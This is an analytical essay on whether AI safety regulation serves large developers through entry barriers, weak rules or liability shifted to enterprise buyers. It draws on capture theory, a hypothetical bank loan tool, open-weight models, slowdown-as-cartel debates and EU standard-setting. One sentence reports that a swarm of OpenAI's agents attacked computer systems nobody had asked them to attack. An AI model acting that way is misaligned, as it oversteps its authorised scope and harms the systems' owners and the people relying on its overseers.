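# AI safety rules and regulatory capture: barriers to entry and the shifting of liability onto enterprise buyers

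## Regulatory capture, entry barriers and liability: the background

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the laws that regulate it, or how they are applied, toward its own interest and away from the public interest. Scholars developed the idea while studying the railroad, airline, trucking and drug industries. Critics now apply it to AI safety rules, such as requirements that firms training AI models test them for dangers and publish the results.

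Critics say that AI safety rules create a barrier to entry, which is a cost or requirement that new firms must meet and that makes it harder for them to compete with established firms. They also say that the rules, together with the certificates and contracts that develop around them, leave the businesses that buy AI to pay when it fails. Critics often make these charges together, but either can be true without the other.

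### A bank, a vendor and a developer

In a hypothetical case, a bank buys a tool that screens loan applications. The vendor, which sells the finished product, built it on a model from a frontier developer, one of the few firms that train the most capable models. The tool misreads irregular income, and for eight months it rejects freelancers who could have repaid their loans. Some of their house purchases fall through. The bank loses good customers and incurs a large legal bill.

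Lawmakers could require the developer to test its model before release, the vendor to measure the tool's error rate, or the bank (the enterprise buyer, or in EU law the "deployer") to offer rejected applicants a human review. An outside auditor could certify the developer, the vendor or the tool itself. The applicants could sue the bank, the only firm they dealt with, or try to sue the vendor and the developer. The bank could sue the vendor, and the vendor could sue the developer.

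A "safety framework" is a written set of rules for assessing and limiting an AI system's dangers, and the term covers three things here. A developer can write its own policy, promising for example to hold back a model that fails certain tests, and can usually rewrite it at will. A legislature can require developers to have a framework and penalize those that break it. A standards body can publish a standard, and an outside body can certify that a firm or product meets it. For the bank, the developer's policy is little more than a promise to the public. A legal requirement raises every covered developer's compliance costs, and so affects how many models the vendor can choose from. The vendor can show a certificate to the bank before the sale and to a court afterwards. Any of these may be irrelevant to the bank's problem if the framework covers only catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons.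 A developer could then comply fully even if the loan tool kept misreading a freelancer's income.

### Why an industry might want regulation

Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is usually something an industry has sought and won, "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article became the founding text of capture theory, although, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

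Stigler began from the state's power to compel, which no private firm has. An industry can ask the state for money, control over the entry of rivals, help against substitute products, or fixed prices. Money is often the worst of these, because it attracts new firms that take a share. American oil refiners, for example, had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to split it with every newcomer. Stigler therefore proposed that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

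Stigler's statistical evidence gave his thesis only modest support. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had many trucks, where rail hauls were long, so trucks were less of a threat, and where the roads were good. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license occupations, gave weaker support. More than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and Stigler called the results "not robust".

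Stigler did not think that politics always favors the largest firms. Small firms have votes and sympathy, and the oil import quotas reflected this. The smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) provides the usual explanation of why voters put up with this. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million people $10 a year and brings five firms $100 million each. The public loses twice what the firms gain. Yet each firm has good reason to spend millions defending the rule, while no citizen has reason to spend an evening reading about it. Anyone who organized the opposition would spend the time and money and share the benefit with millions who did nothing. Stigler, as ProMarket (2021) recounts, concluded from Olson that a compact group of producers will organize better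 than scattered consumers. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the argument to AI. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather leave most problems to the general law of injury, contract and fraud.

However, self-interest alone makes a poor public argument. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how moral arguments fill this gap, using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because the bars are their competition. A politician can give both groups what they want and justify the law on moral grounds.

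The details of the rule matter a good deal to this theory. Yandle wrote in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers like a ban on Sunday sales but would have no use for a ban on Sunday drinking. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did the interests tied to high-sulfur coal in the eastern states, but western miners, who dug cleaner coal, did not.

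The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere and that the alliance need not be cynical. It argues that a large developer can welcome a costly rule if the rule costs smaller competitors more, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. This is a coherent explanation of why such a rule might pass, but it does not settle whether the rule does any good, because the advocates may be right about the risks.

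### Capture by weak rules

In Stigler's account, a captured regulator keeps rivals out, but a regulator can also serve an industry by regulating it less strictly. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where organized firms make regulation less strict than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. They think most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades are of this kind. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the lenders they supervised. Carpenter and Moss also see reason to expect more corrosive capture, because looser rules lower costs for the whole industry and firms can therefore agree to ask for them, whereas an entry barrier helps some firms and hurts others.

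*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observes that AI commentators mostly use "regulatory capture" in Stigler's sense. The 17 policy experts interviewed for the paper in early 2024 worried more about rules that were too weak, or about no rules at all. One feared that industry would get requirements moved from the developers of general-purpose models to deployers. In the loan case, the developer would have fewer duties and the bank more. This would be both corrosive capture and a shift of burden, and it would, if anything, lower the barrier to new developers.

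### What counts as proof

Accusations of regulatory capture are easy to make. Carpenter and Moss require anyone making one to give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Suppose the largest developers lobby for a law that lets banks use only models from certified developers, and the legislature passes it. To show regulatory capture, a critic would first have to say what the public interest is, perhaps fewer wrongly rejected loan applications at a reasonable price. The critic would then have to show that the law departs from that interest, for instance because certification costs millions and tests nothing relevant to lending. Finally, the critic would need evidence that the lobbying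 caused the departure. It would not be enough to show that large developers had a motive or benefited from the law.

Much of the well-known evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that its supervision was almost entirely nominal and that it would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter and is not direct evidence of what the commission did. They find the evidence of industry action and intent incomplete even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider probably the closest thing to a proven American case.

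This standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss admit that it may miss real cases, since firms rarely document their efforts to bend a rule. They accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common. The public interest is the hardest element to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests the purpose stated in the statute as one workable measure. This helps when an agency drifts from its mandate, but much less when industry is accused of shaping the statute itself. That is the usual accusation in AI, where many of the rules are still bills.

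Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new regime, and weak when the regulation still does more good than harm but less good than it should. A weakly captured rule may still be quite strict. Proof that developers shaped a safety law to their advantage would not by itself be a reason to repeal it, since the law could still do more good than harm.

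### Incumbents can gain from a rule nobody captured

Even useful safety rules can favor large firms. The economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of drug regulation, where large established companies can bear the expense of proving that a drug is safe and effective more easily than small innovators can (summarized in Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show that established firms would still have an advantage if the regulator had no bias toward any firm and all firms had equal political influence.

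In the model, a regulator must decide when to approve a drug whose true danger, μ, it cannot see. It observes the harm accumulated in trials up to time t, X(t) = μt + σz(t), which is the true danger multiplied by time, plus random noise scaled by σ. A bad approval would permanently damage the regulator's reputation, so it waits until its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold. The threshold is stricter when the regulator is more uncertain, because it can still learn more by waiting.

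The regulator's uncertainty about a drug after time t is S(t) = 1/(1/s + t/σ²), where s is the initial uncertainty. For an unfamiliar firm, s is larger because the regulator knows neither the drug nor the firm's habits. For example, if σ² is 1, s might be 1 for a firm whose habits the regulator knows completely and 2 for an unfamiliar firm. Uncertainty then falls to one half after one unit of time for the familiar firm's drug and after one and a half units for the unfamiliar firm's. Familiar firms therefore win approval sooner on average, and within limits this holds even for a familiar firm with a poor safety record.

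Entering a market early also speeds approval. If the first drug for a disease cures half of the patients, an equally good second drug can cure only half of those who remain, a quarter of the total. Fewer desperate patients press for the second drug's approval, so it takes longer. Large firms submit more drugs and often reach new markets first, so they benefit in both ways.

The data fit this account reasonably well. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 new drugs submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration from 1979 to 2000, and attributed the large firms' advantage mainly to familiarity and early entry. Large firms' benefiting from regulation is therefore not enough to show that they arranged it, though people often make that inference. The finding does not show that capture is rare, since political clout increases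 the early entrant's advantage in Carpenter's model. The model also concerns approval before sale, and a law that merely requires a developer to publish a safety framework gives the regulator nothing to approve.

### Who pays when the tool fails

Liability for the rejected loans depends first on the law of negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The bank may have been careless if it never checked a sample of the tool's rejections. Lending and anti-discrimination statutes may give applicants a better route against the bank than negligence does. A negligence claim against the developer is harder, since the applicants have no relationship with it and courts are generally reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. A defendant can offer a certificate under a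 safety framework as evidence that it took reasonable care. Lawmakers can give that certificate more weight by creating a rebuttable presumption, which means the court assumes a certified firm took reasonable care unless the claimant proves otherwise. They can go further and create a safe harbor, which protects a firm from liability altogether if it meets the stated conditions.

Product liability can make the seller of a defective product pay even if the seller took every care. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the seller was careless. This would be a strong claim against the vendor if its software had set the dose on a hospital pump. It is a poor fit for the loan case because product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, and the rejected applicants lost money and opportunities. Courts have also disagreed about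 whether software is a product at all.

Contracts then divide the loss among the firms. The vendor might give the bank an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses from a stated kind of claim, but one that covers only copyright claims would be useless here. The vendor will probably also want a liability cap, a limit on what the bank can recover. Suppose the bank pays $300,000 a year for the tool, the cap equals one year's fees, and the rejected applicants cost the bank $4 million. The bank recovers at most $300,000 and bears the other $3.7 million, even if the vendor's software was entirely at fault. The cap does not bind the applicants, who never signed it and can still sue the bank for everything. The vendor may face a similar cap in its own contract with the developer. None of this is regulatory capture, because no one has influenced any regulation. The bank simply signed a contract, perhaps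 for a lower price. Capture would become a question if developers or vendors persuaded lawmakers to write the same result into law, for example through a safe harbor that protects a certified developer and leaves the bank exposed.

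## The case that safety rules protect large AI developers

Most accusations of regulatory capture in AI are about barriers to entry, and they usually name a company. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he thought was damaging startups. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Axios reported the next month that Sacks had called the proposal regulatory capture too.

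Others had made the charge before him. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the "bootleggers" of AI, who back regulation out of self-interest, were chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that month that if the fear campaigns succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI".

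### The argument step by step

Ng and Sacks are making a claim about motive. The more careful version of the argument does without one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute holds that AI companies are often the authors of the rules that bind them, because lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Only a few firms know how to build and test frontier models.
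2. Lawmakers who want safety rules therefore rely on those firms for advice.
3. The firms recommend what they already do, so the rules add little to their own costs.
4. Everyone else has to pay for the change, and some firms cannot afford it.

The R Street Institute argues that firms that advise on a law can help define who counts as a developer and draw the categories so that others bear the cost. It adds that large companies already have lobbyists, while an entrepreneur who has not yet started a company has none.

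R Street's own account of the market, however, somewhat weakens the claim about expertise. R Street reports that leadership at the frontier has moved among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. It plausibly sees this competition as the reason leading firms would want protection. But if about fifteen firms understand the technology, lawmakers can get advice from companies with conflicting interests, and the leaders have less control over that advice.

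Whether a rule that copies existing practice hurts rivals depends mainly on which companies it covers. Suppose a law requires developers to write a safety framework, test each new model against it and pay for an outside audit, at a total cost of $5 million a year. A company with $5 billion in revenue that already does these things would spend nothing extra, while a newcomer with $20 million in revenue would have to spend a quarter of it. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the newcomer would spend nothing and the smallest company covered would spend 1 percent of its revenue. Amodei says he wants rules of this sort, and according to Lawfare, he has repeatedly stressed that regulation should reduce the hurdles for smaller companies not working at the frontier.

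A rule could still hurt the firms it exempts. Investors may hesitate to fund a company that will become subject to the rule once it grows. The bank in the loan case may ask every vendor for documents that the law requires only from the largest developers. A startup may also depend on a model whose developer the law does cover. These effects are possible, but they are weaker than a direct cost, and a critic needs evidence that they occur. Turning voluntary policies into law also takes away the incumbents' freedom to rewrite them when they become inconvenient, a loss that compliance budgets don't include.

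A size threshold would normally exempt startups whose models fall below it. The conservative columnist Erick Erickson overlooks this in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), where he warns that if federal approval depended on how large a model is, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not. His warning makes sense only for a startup that wants to train a very large model, and such a startup already faces the much greater cost of chips. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, note that OpenAI needed tens of thousands of specialized chips at about $40,000 each. Twenty thousand of them would cost $800 million, so a $5 million audit would hardly determine whether the startup went ahead.

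The entry-barrier argument is much stronger against licensing than against a duty to publish a safety framework, though people who make it seldom separate the two. A licensing agency can refuse a firm or keep it waiting, even if the firm can easily afford the paperwork. Carpenter's work on drug approval gives a reason to expect that unfamiliar firms would wait longest, even without any favoritism. Crombie and Nicastro were objecting to a licensing agency for the development of large models, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the Senate in 2023.

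The philosopher Thomas Metcalf, in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), argues that features of the AI industry invite capture and that injustices would follow from it. R Street, citing a study of the same problem, mentions two such features: public panics about technology, and an industry that knows far more than its regulators. Capture would be unfair to new entrants, who would pay to prevent dangers their products might not pose; to customers, who would pay more for a narrower choice; and to the public, who would rely for their safety on rules chosen for their effect on competitors.

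R Street's remedy is "private ordering", in which standards bodies, insurers and rival certifiers set the rules and lose business if their assurances prove worthless. One of its models is the credit-rating agency, a poor choice because issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Private rules can also keep firms out. If large developers dominate the standards body and every bank requires its certificate, a newcomer is in much the same position as under a captured law.

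### Open-weight developers

An open-weight developer publishes the trained parameters of its model, so anyone can download, modify and run it. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards, watch how people use it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. A company that sells access through its own servers can do all of this. A law requiring these controls would add to that company's expenses but make open release impossible.

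I find this the most persuasive part of the argument, and it has little to do with the size of the firm.

Erickson thinks Meta is the most exposed competitor, though by his account it made over $60 billion in profit last year and could pay for any number of audits. Startups would be hurt indirectly, because many of them build on open models instead of training their own. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that Sacks gave two examples in July 2026, the coding company Cursor and the startup Thinking Machines, which both built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Sacks was attacking the suggestion that intellectual property theft had tainted such models, not a safety rule, but a safety rule that stopped their release would affect the same companies.

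In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, and they did. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger of such lock-in to letting the makers of patented drugs design the approval process for generics and make it so costly that no generic reaches the market.

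The comparison with generic drugs is weak in one respect. A generic contains the same active ingredient as a drug that has already passed its trials, so a regulator would learn very little from repeating them. An open-weight model is a new product with its own behavior, and its users can alter it, so a regulator might learn a great deal from testing it.

The heavier burden on open-weight developers may also reflect the greater risk of open release. If a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, publishing its weights would be worse than selling access to it, because the developer could not take the weights back. A rule that fell hardest on open release would then serve the public, even if it also increased Anthropic's sales. If models pose no such danger, the same rule mostly protects companies that keep their weights private. People who disagree about the danger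 will therefore disagree about whether the rule is a case of regulatory capture, and evidence about lobbying will not settle that part of the dispute.

### The charge that an agreed slowdown would be a cartel

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators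 this access, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability.

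A cartel is an agreement among competitors to charge more or produce less than they would if they competed, and American antitrust law forbids it. A slowdown in AI development could work the same way. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year to replace their best model every six months. If they agree to replace it once a year, both can spend less and sell the old model for longer without fear that the other will release a better one. Their customers wait longer for an improved model. Cartels often break down because members cheat in secret. Amodei wants evaluators inside each company to verify safety commitments, but they would also be well placed to catch this cheating. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which could raise antitrust concerns.

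His request to the government was fairly modest. He wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need its support. In a passage Erickson quotes, he said that for antitrust reasons it would help if the government were to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". He was asking officials to take part, not to suspend the law, although "enable" could turn out to mean an exemption.

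Critics outside the free-market camp also object. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

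Amodei replies that commercial competition pushes every company to take more risk. A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that do not, so the companies have to slow down together. Sacks answered, as Constantin also reports, that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree among themselves not to build it. But antitrust law may forbid such an agreement between rivals. Each company could lawfully slow down by itself, though it would then lose customers to the others, as Amodei describes.

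Those who call a slowdown agreement a cartel also have to explain what happens to the companies outside it. Erickson estimates that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down by a year and Meta did not, Meta would overtake them. A slowdown that bound only the companies that agreed to it would therefore make entry easier. It would benefit those companies for long only if the law held back everyone else near the frontier. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, seems to have this in mind when he writes that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat". Amodei gave this suspicion some support in November, when he included speed limits among his principles for legislation.

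So far the companies have obtained nothing of the kind. In late September President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A voluntary accord does not keep rivals out, and companies that press ahead are not restricting output.

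### Accusers with interests of their own

Many of the accusers would profit if there were no regulation. Andreessen and Sacks invest in technology companies, Ng runs a fund that builds AI startups, LeCun worked for a company that published open-weight models, and Crombie co-founded a technology company. Critics suspect "reverse regulatory capture," in which a business protests against capture to defeat a rule that would cost it money. The tactic can work well because people who distrust large companies are quick to believe that one of them wrote the rule.

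The argument can be right even if the people making it have interests of their own. The cost of an audit to a startup and the speed of a licensing agency don't depend on who complains about them. The accusers' interests matter when a listener has to take their word for something, which happens mostly with claims about motives. Sacks, for example, has a stake in the dispute and opposes Anthropic, and he is describing the company's private wishes when he says that it "doesn't want to have the competition".

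Amodei says that he began working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before Anthropic existed, which is some evidence that he is sincere. His sincerity has no bearing on whether his proposals would keep rivals out, since Yandle's bootleggers benefit just as much when the Baptists are sincere. Erickson points out that some of Anthropic's investors also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. They may be protecting an investment, or they may have invested because they were already worried about AI, and the payments are consistent with either motive. Erickson adds that Claude wrote nearly all of his column and, when asked to put the evidence together, described a well-orchestrated campaign for capture, but this is not further evidence of one.

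### What evidence could contradict the argument

If large developers want safety rules as a barrier to entry, they should press for strict ones and resist exemptions for small firms. A record of lobbying to weaken the rules, or to spare startups, would be strong evidence against that motive, but the rules could still create a barrier by accident. In that case, compliance should take a clearly larger share of revenue from the firms that could challenge the leaders than from the leaders. A rule that covers only giants that already comply would not raise any firm's costs by much.

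The argument also predicts that after a strict law takes effect, fewer new developers will appear, fewer companies will release open weights, and prices will fall more slowly than they would have otherwise. A drop in new developers would be weak evidence alone, because high chip prices could also cause it. The evidence would be stronger if the drop began just above the law's threshold and did not affect firms below it.

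Companies that wanted a cartel would insist that any slowdown also bind outsiders, and would abandon the slowdown if Congress refused to require this. The cartel charge would be hard to sustain against a leading developer that kept holding back its models while Meta caught up, because the developer would be acting against its commercial interest.

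## The case that weak rules written by industry are the greater danger

Other critics expect the lobbying record to show large developers pressing for weaker rules. They think a large developer gains most from having no safety rules at all. If rules are unavoidable, it gains from having them arrive late, or from drafting and interpreting them itself. In the loan case, the danger would be a law that requires so little of the developer and the vendor that nobody checks how the tool treats freelancers.

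Delay helps a company that is already selling, because customers come to depend on the product and a strict rule then takes away something they use. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared this to Uber, which disrupted the taxi commissions and left them to legalize it afterwards. Another recalled that Facebook enabled racially targeted housing advertisements, and said that officials had sometimes left old rules unenforced online for ten years because they did not understand what was happening.

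These critics also worry about laws that copy the leading companies' current practice, but their concern is that the practice may not be good enough, rather than that rivals cannot afford it. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, complains that companies convinced the US government to let industry expertise lead. Large parts of the industry fought even SB 1047, a California bill with documentation and review requirements for a narrow class of advanced models.

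### What policy experts feared

Wei and colleagues interviewed two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and ten people or groups from think tanks, advocacy organizations and a foundation. Nobody they approached worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer asked what regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it, then showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

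Most of the experts feared weak rules, including exemptions for particular companies, feeble requirements in binding law, and industry self-regulation. One described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model counts as advanced. Only three experts discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it explained much. One said that developers had not yet commercialized their products successfully enough to want regulation that keeps out competitors, though the leading developers now have. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

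The choice of experts may have influenced this result. Wei and colleagues sought people with differing ideologies, but a group of startup founders might well have worried more about barriers to entry.

A mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives some support to the worry about moving requirements from developers to deployers. In it, the developer of a general-purpose AI model chooses how safe and capable to make it, and a specialist firm then adapts it to a particular use. A weak minimum safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the product less safe than no standard would, probably because the developer can do less safety work if the law obliges the specialist to reach the minimum anyway. Suitable standards for both firms can make the product safer and more capable than it would be without regulation. For the loan tool, this would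 be an argument against regulating the vendor and the bank but not the developer.

The experts named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies tell policymakers that regulation would cost the United States an "AI arms race" with China. |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold dinners and private meetings, and officials fear that declining to meet them would look like a snub. |
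| Academic capture | 10 | University researchers need companies' computing power, so they may choose questions that are useful to the companies. |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. |
| Status | 7 | Executives dismiss outside experts as out of date, and officials want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets. |

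These are counts of opinions about which channels matter, from people who had just seen a list of them. Agenda-setting is also so broad that almost anything a company tells a policymaker could count. The argument about China is at least specific enough to dispute. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling safety oversight to win the race makes a country more secure. Abiri argues that national security requires stronger rules.

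Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the French startup Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the AI Act. This is a good example of the revolving door between government and industry, but a poor example of large incumbents protecting themselves, because Mistral was a newcomer and a weaker law would have helped it compete with much larger American companies.

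Most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Wei and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of capture, and note that accusations made during a debate can be premature.

### Counting cases in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture, drawn from earlier research and media reports. The researchers looked for these patterns in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, or about two and a half per article.

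The most common cases fell into two groups. "Narrative capture" covers claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" and complaints about red tape. "Elusion of law" covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. Birhane and colleagues also discuss lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers, political donations, and officials who own shares in companies they regulate.

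A count like this is useful for identifying the tactics companies use. It shows that press coverage of AI policy contains many reports of companies resisting rules, and that these reports feature public argument more than, say, the revolving door. It cannot show how often companies use each tactic, because newspapers cover speeches at summits but usually not quiet meetings. It also does not measure success, since a case can come from an article about a company that lobbied and lost.

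A harder problem is that the categories include conduct that may not be capture. Regulation does sometimes stifle innovation, so a company that tells a legislature this may be right. Carpenter and Moss would ask whether the argument moved policy away from the public interest, and finding it in an article does not show that it did. Training a model on copyrighted books without permission may be illegal, but it is not the same as influencing copyright law. The 249 cases are therefore better described as evidence of pressure on regulation and resistance to it than as instances of capture.

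### Safety work as an argument against oversight

A company can also weaken oversight by doing safety work and pointing to it. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, start from a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003, when file-sharing software was undermining copyright. A company can design its technology to avoid an existing law, or it can try to change the law. Wu thought companies pursued change mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use technical measures both to avoid laws and to change them.

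Their examples of avoidance mostly concern data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to share encrypted data that could link online advertisements to purchases in shops. Google said the encryption prevented it and its partners from seeing users' personally identifiable information. That claim supports an argument that privacy law does not apply, even though Google learns more about whether its advertising works. Google also told the EU in 2021 that privacy-enhancing techniques would make it difficult to give regulators the direct access to datasets that a draft of the AI Act required.

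Yew and Judge think that developers' safety policies make the companies look like the technical authorities and make self-regulation look sufficient. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land in advance to stop a larger fire from spreading. Companies have also cited the immaturity of testing as a reason for lawmakers to hold back. In 2024 Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

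This argument could be a delaying tactic, or it could be good advice, since a law requiring a worthless test would cost money and falsely reassure people. One way to tell is to see what the company says once the tests improve. Amodei was calling for mandatory testing by June 2026, which makes his 2024 argument look more like advice, although other companies that have made similar arguments may still be trying to delay regulation.

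Yew and Judge do not say that the safety measures fail to protect anyone. They come closest to showing an effect in their discussion of open-source software. Google asked the EU to leave it outside the AI Act, and the final law contains an exemption that does not cover high-risk systems. But hobbyists and small firms also benefit from the exemption, so Google's request does not prove that the exemption was against the public interest.

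### Who writes the EU's technical standards

The EU is a more concrete case, because private committees there write standards with legal force. The AI Act classifies software that judges creditworthiness as high-risk, so the vendor of the loan tool would have to manage its risks, use suitable data and make it sufficiently accurate. The Act leaves much of the detail open. For example, it requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but doesn't specify how many wrongly rejected freelancers that would allow.

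In May 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and delegations from national standards bodies vote on them. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A vendor that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning the law treats its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers. Most vendors of high-risk systems can assess their own conformity. A committee that decides how vendors must look for bias therefore largely decides what the law requires. As of February 2026, the Commission had not published a reference to any standard for the AI Act.

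CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used LinkedIn and other online material to identify 143 people who appeared to take part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, or 55 percent in total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200.

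In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority. A year later it cited a questionnaire, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The difference might come from how consultants were counted. Corporate Europe Observatory included 24 consultants in the business group. Had it not, the business share would have been 38 percent instead of 55. The lower figure would be misleading if large companies pay the consultants, as some of the Observatory's sources suggested, but consultants do not have to disclose their clients.

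American corporations employed nearly a quarter of the 54 company representatives, or about 13 people. Civil society had the same number, so "Big Tech" does not dominate the head count. The evidence about procedure is stronger. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert heard people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then learned that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

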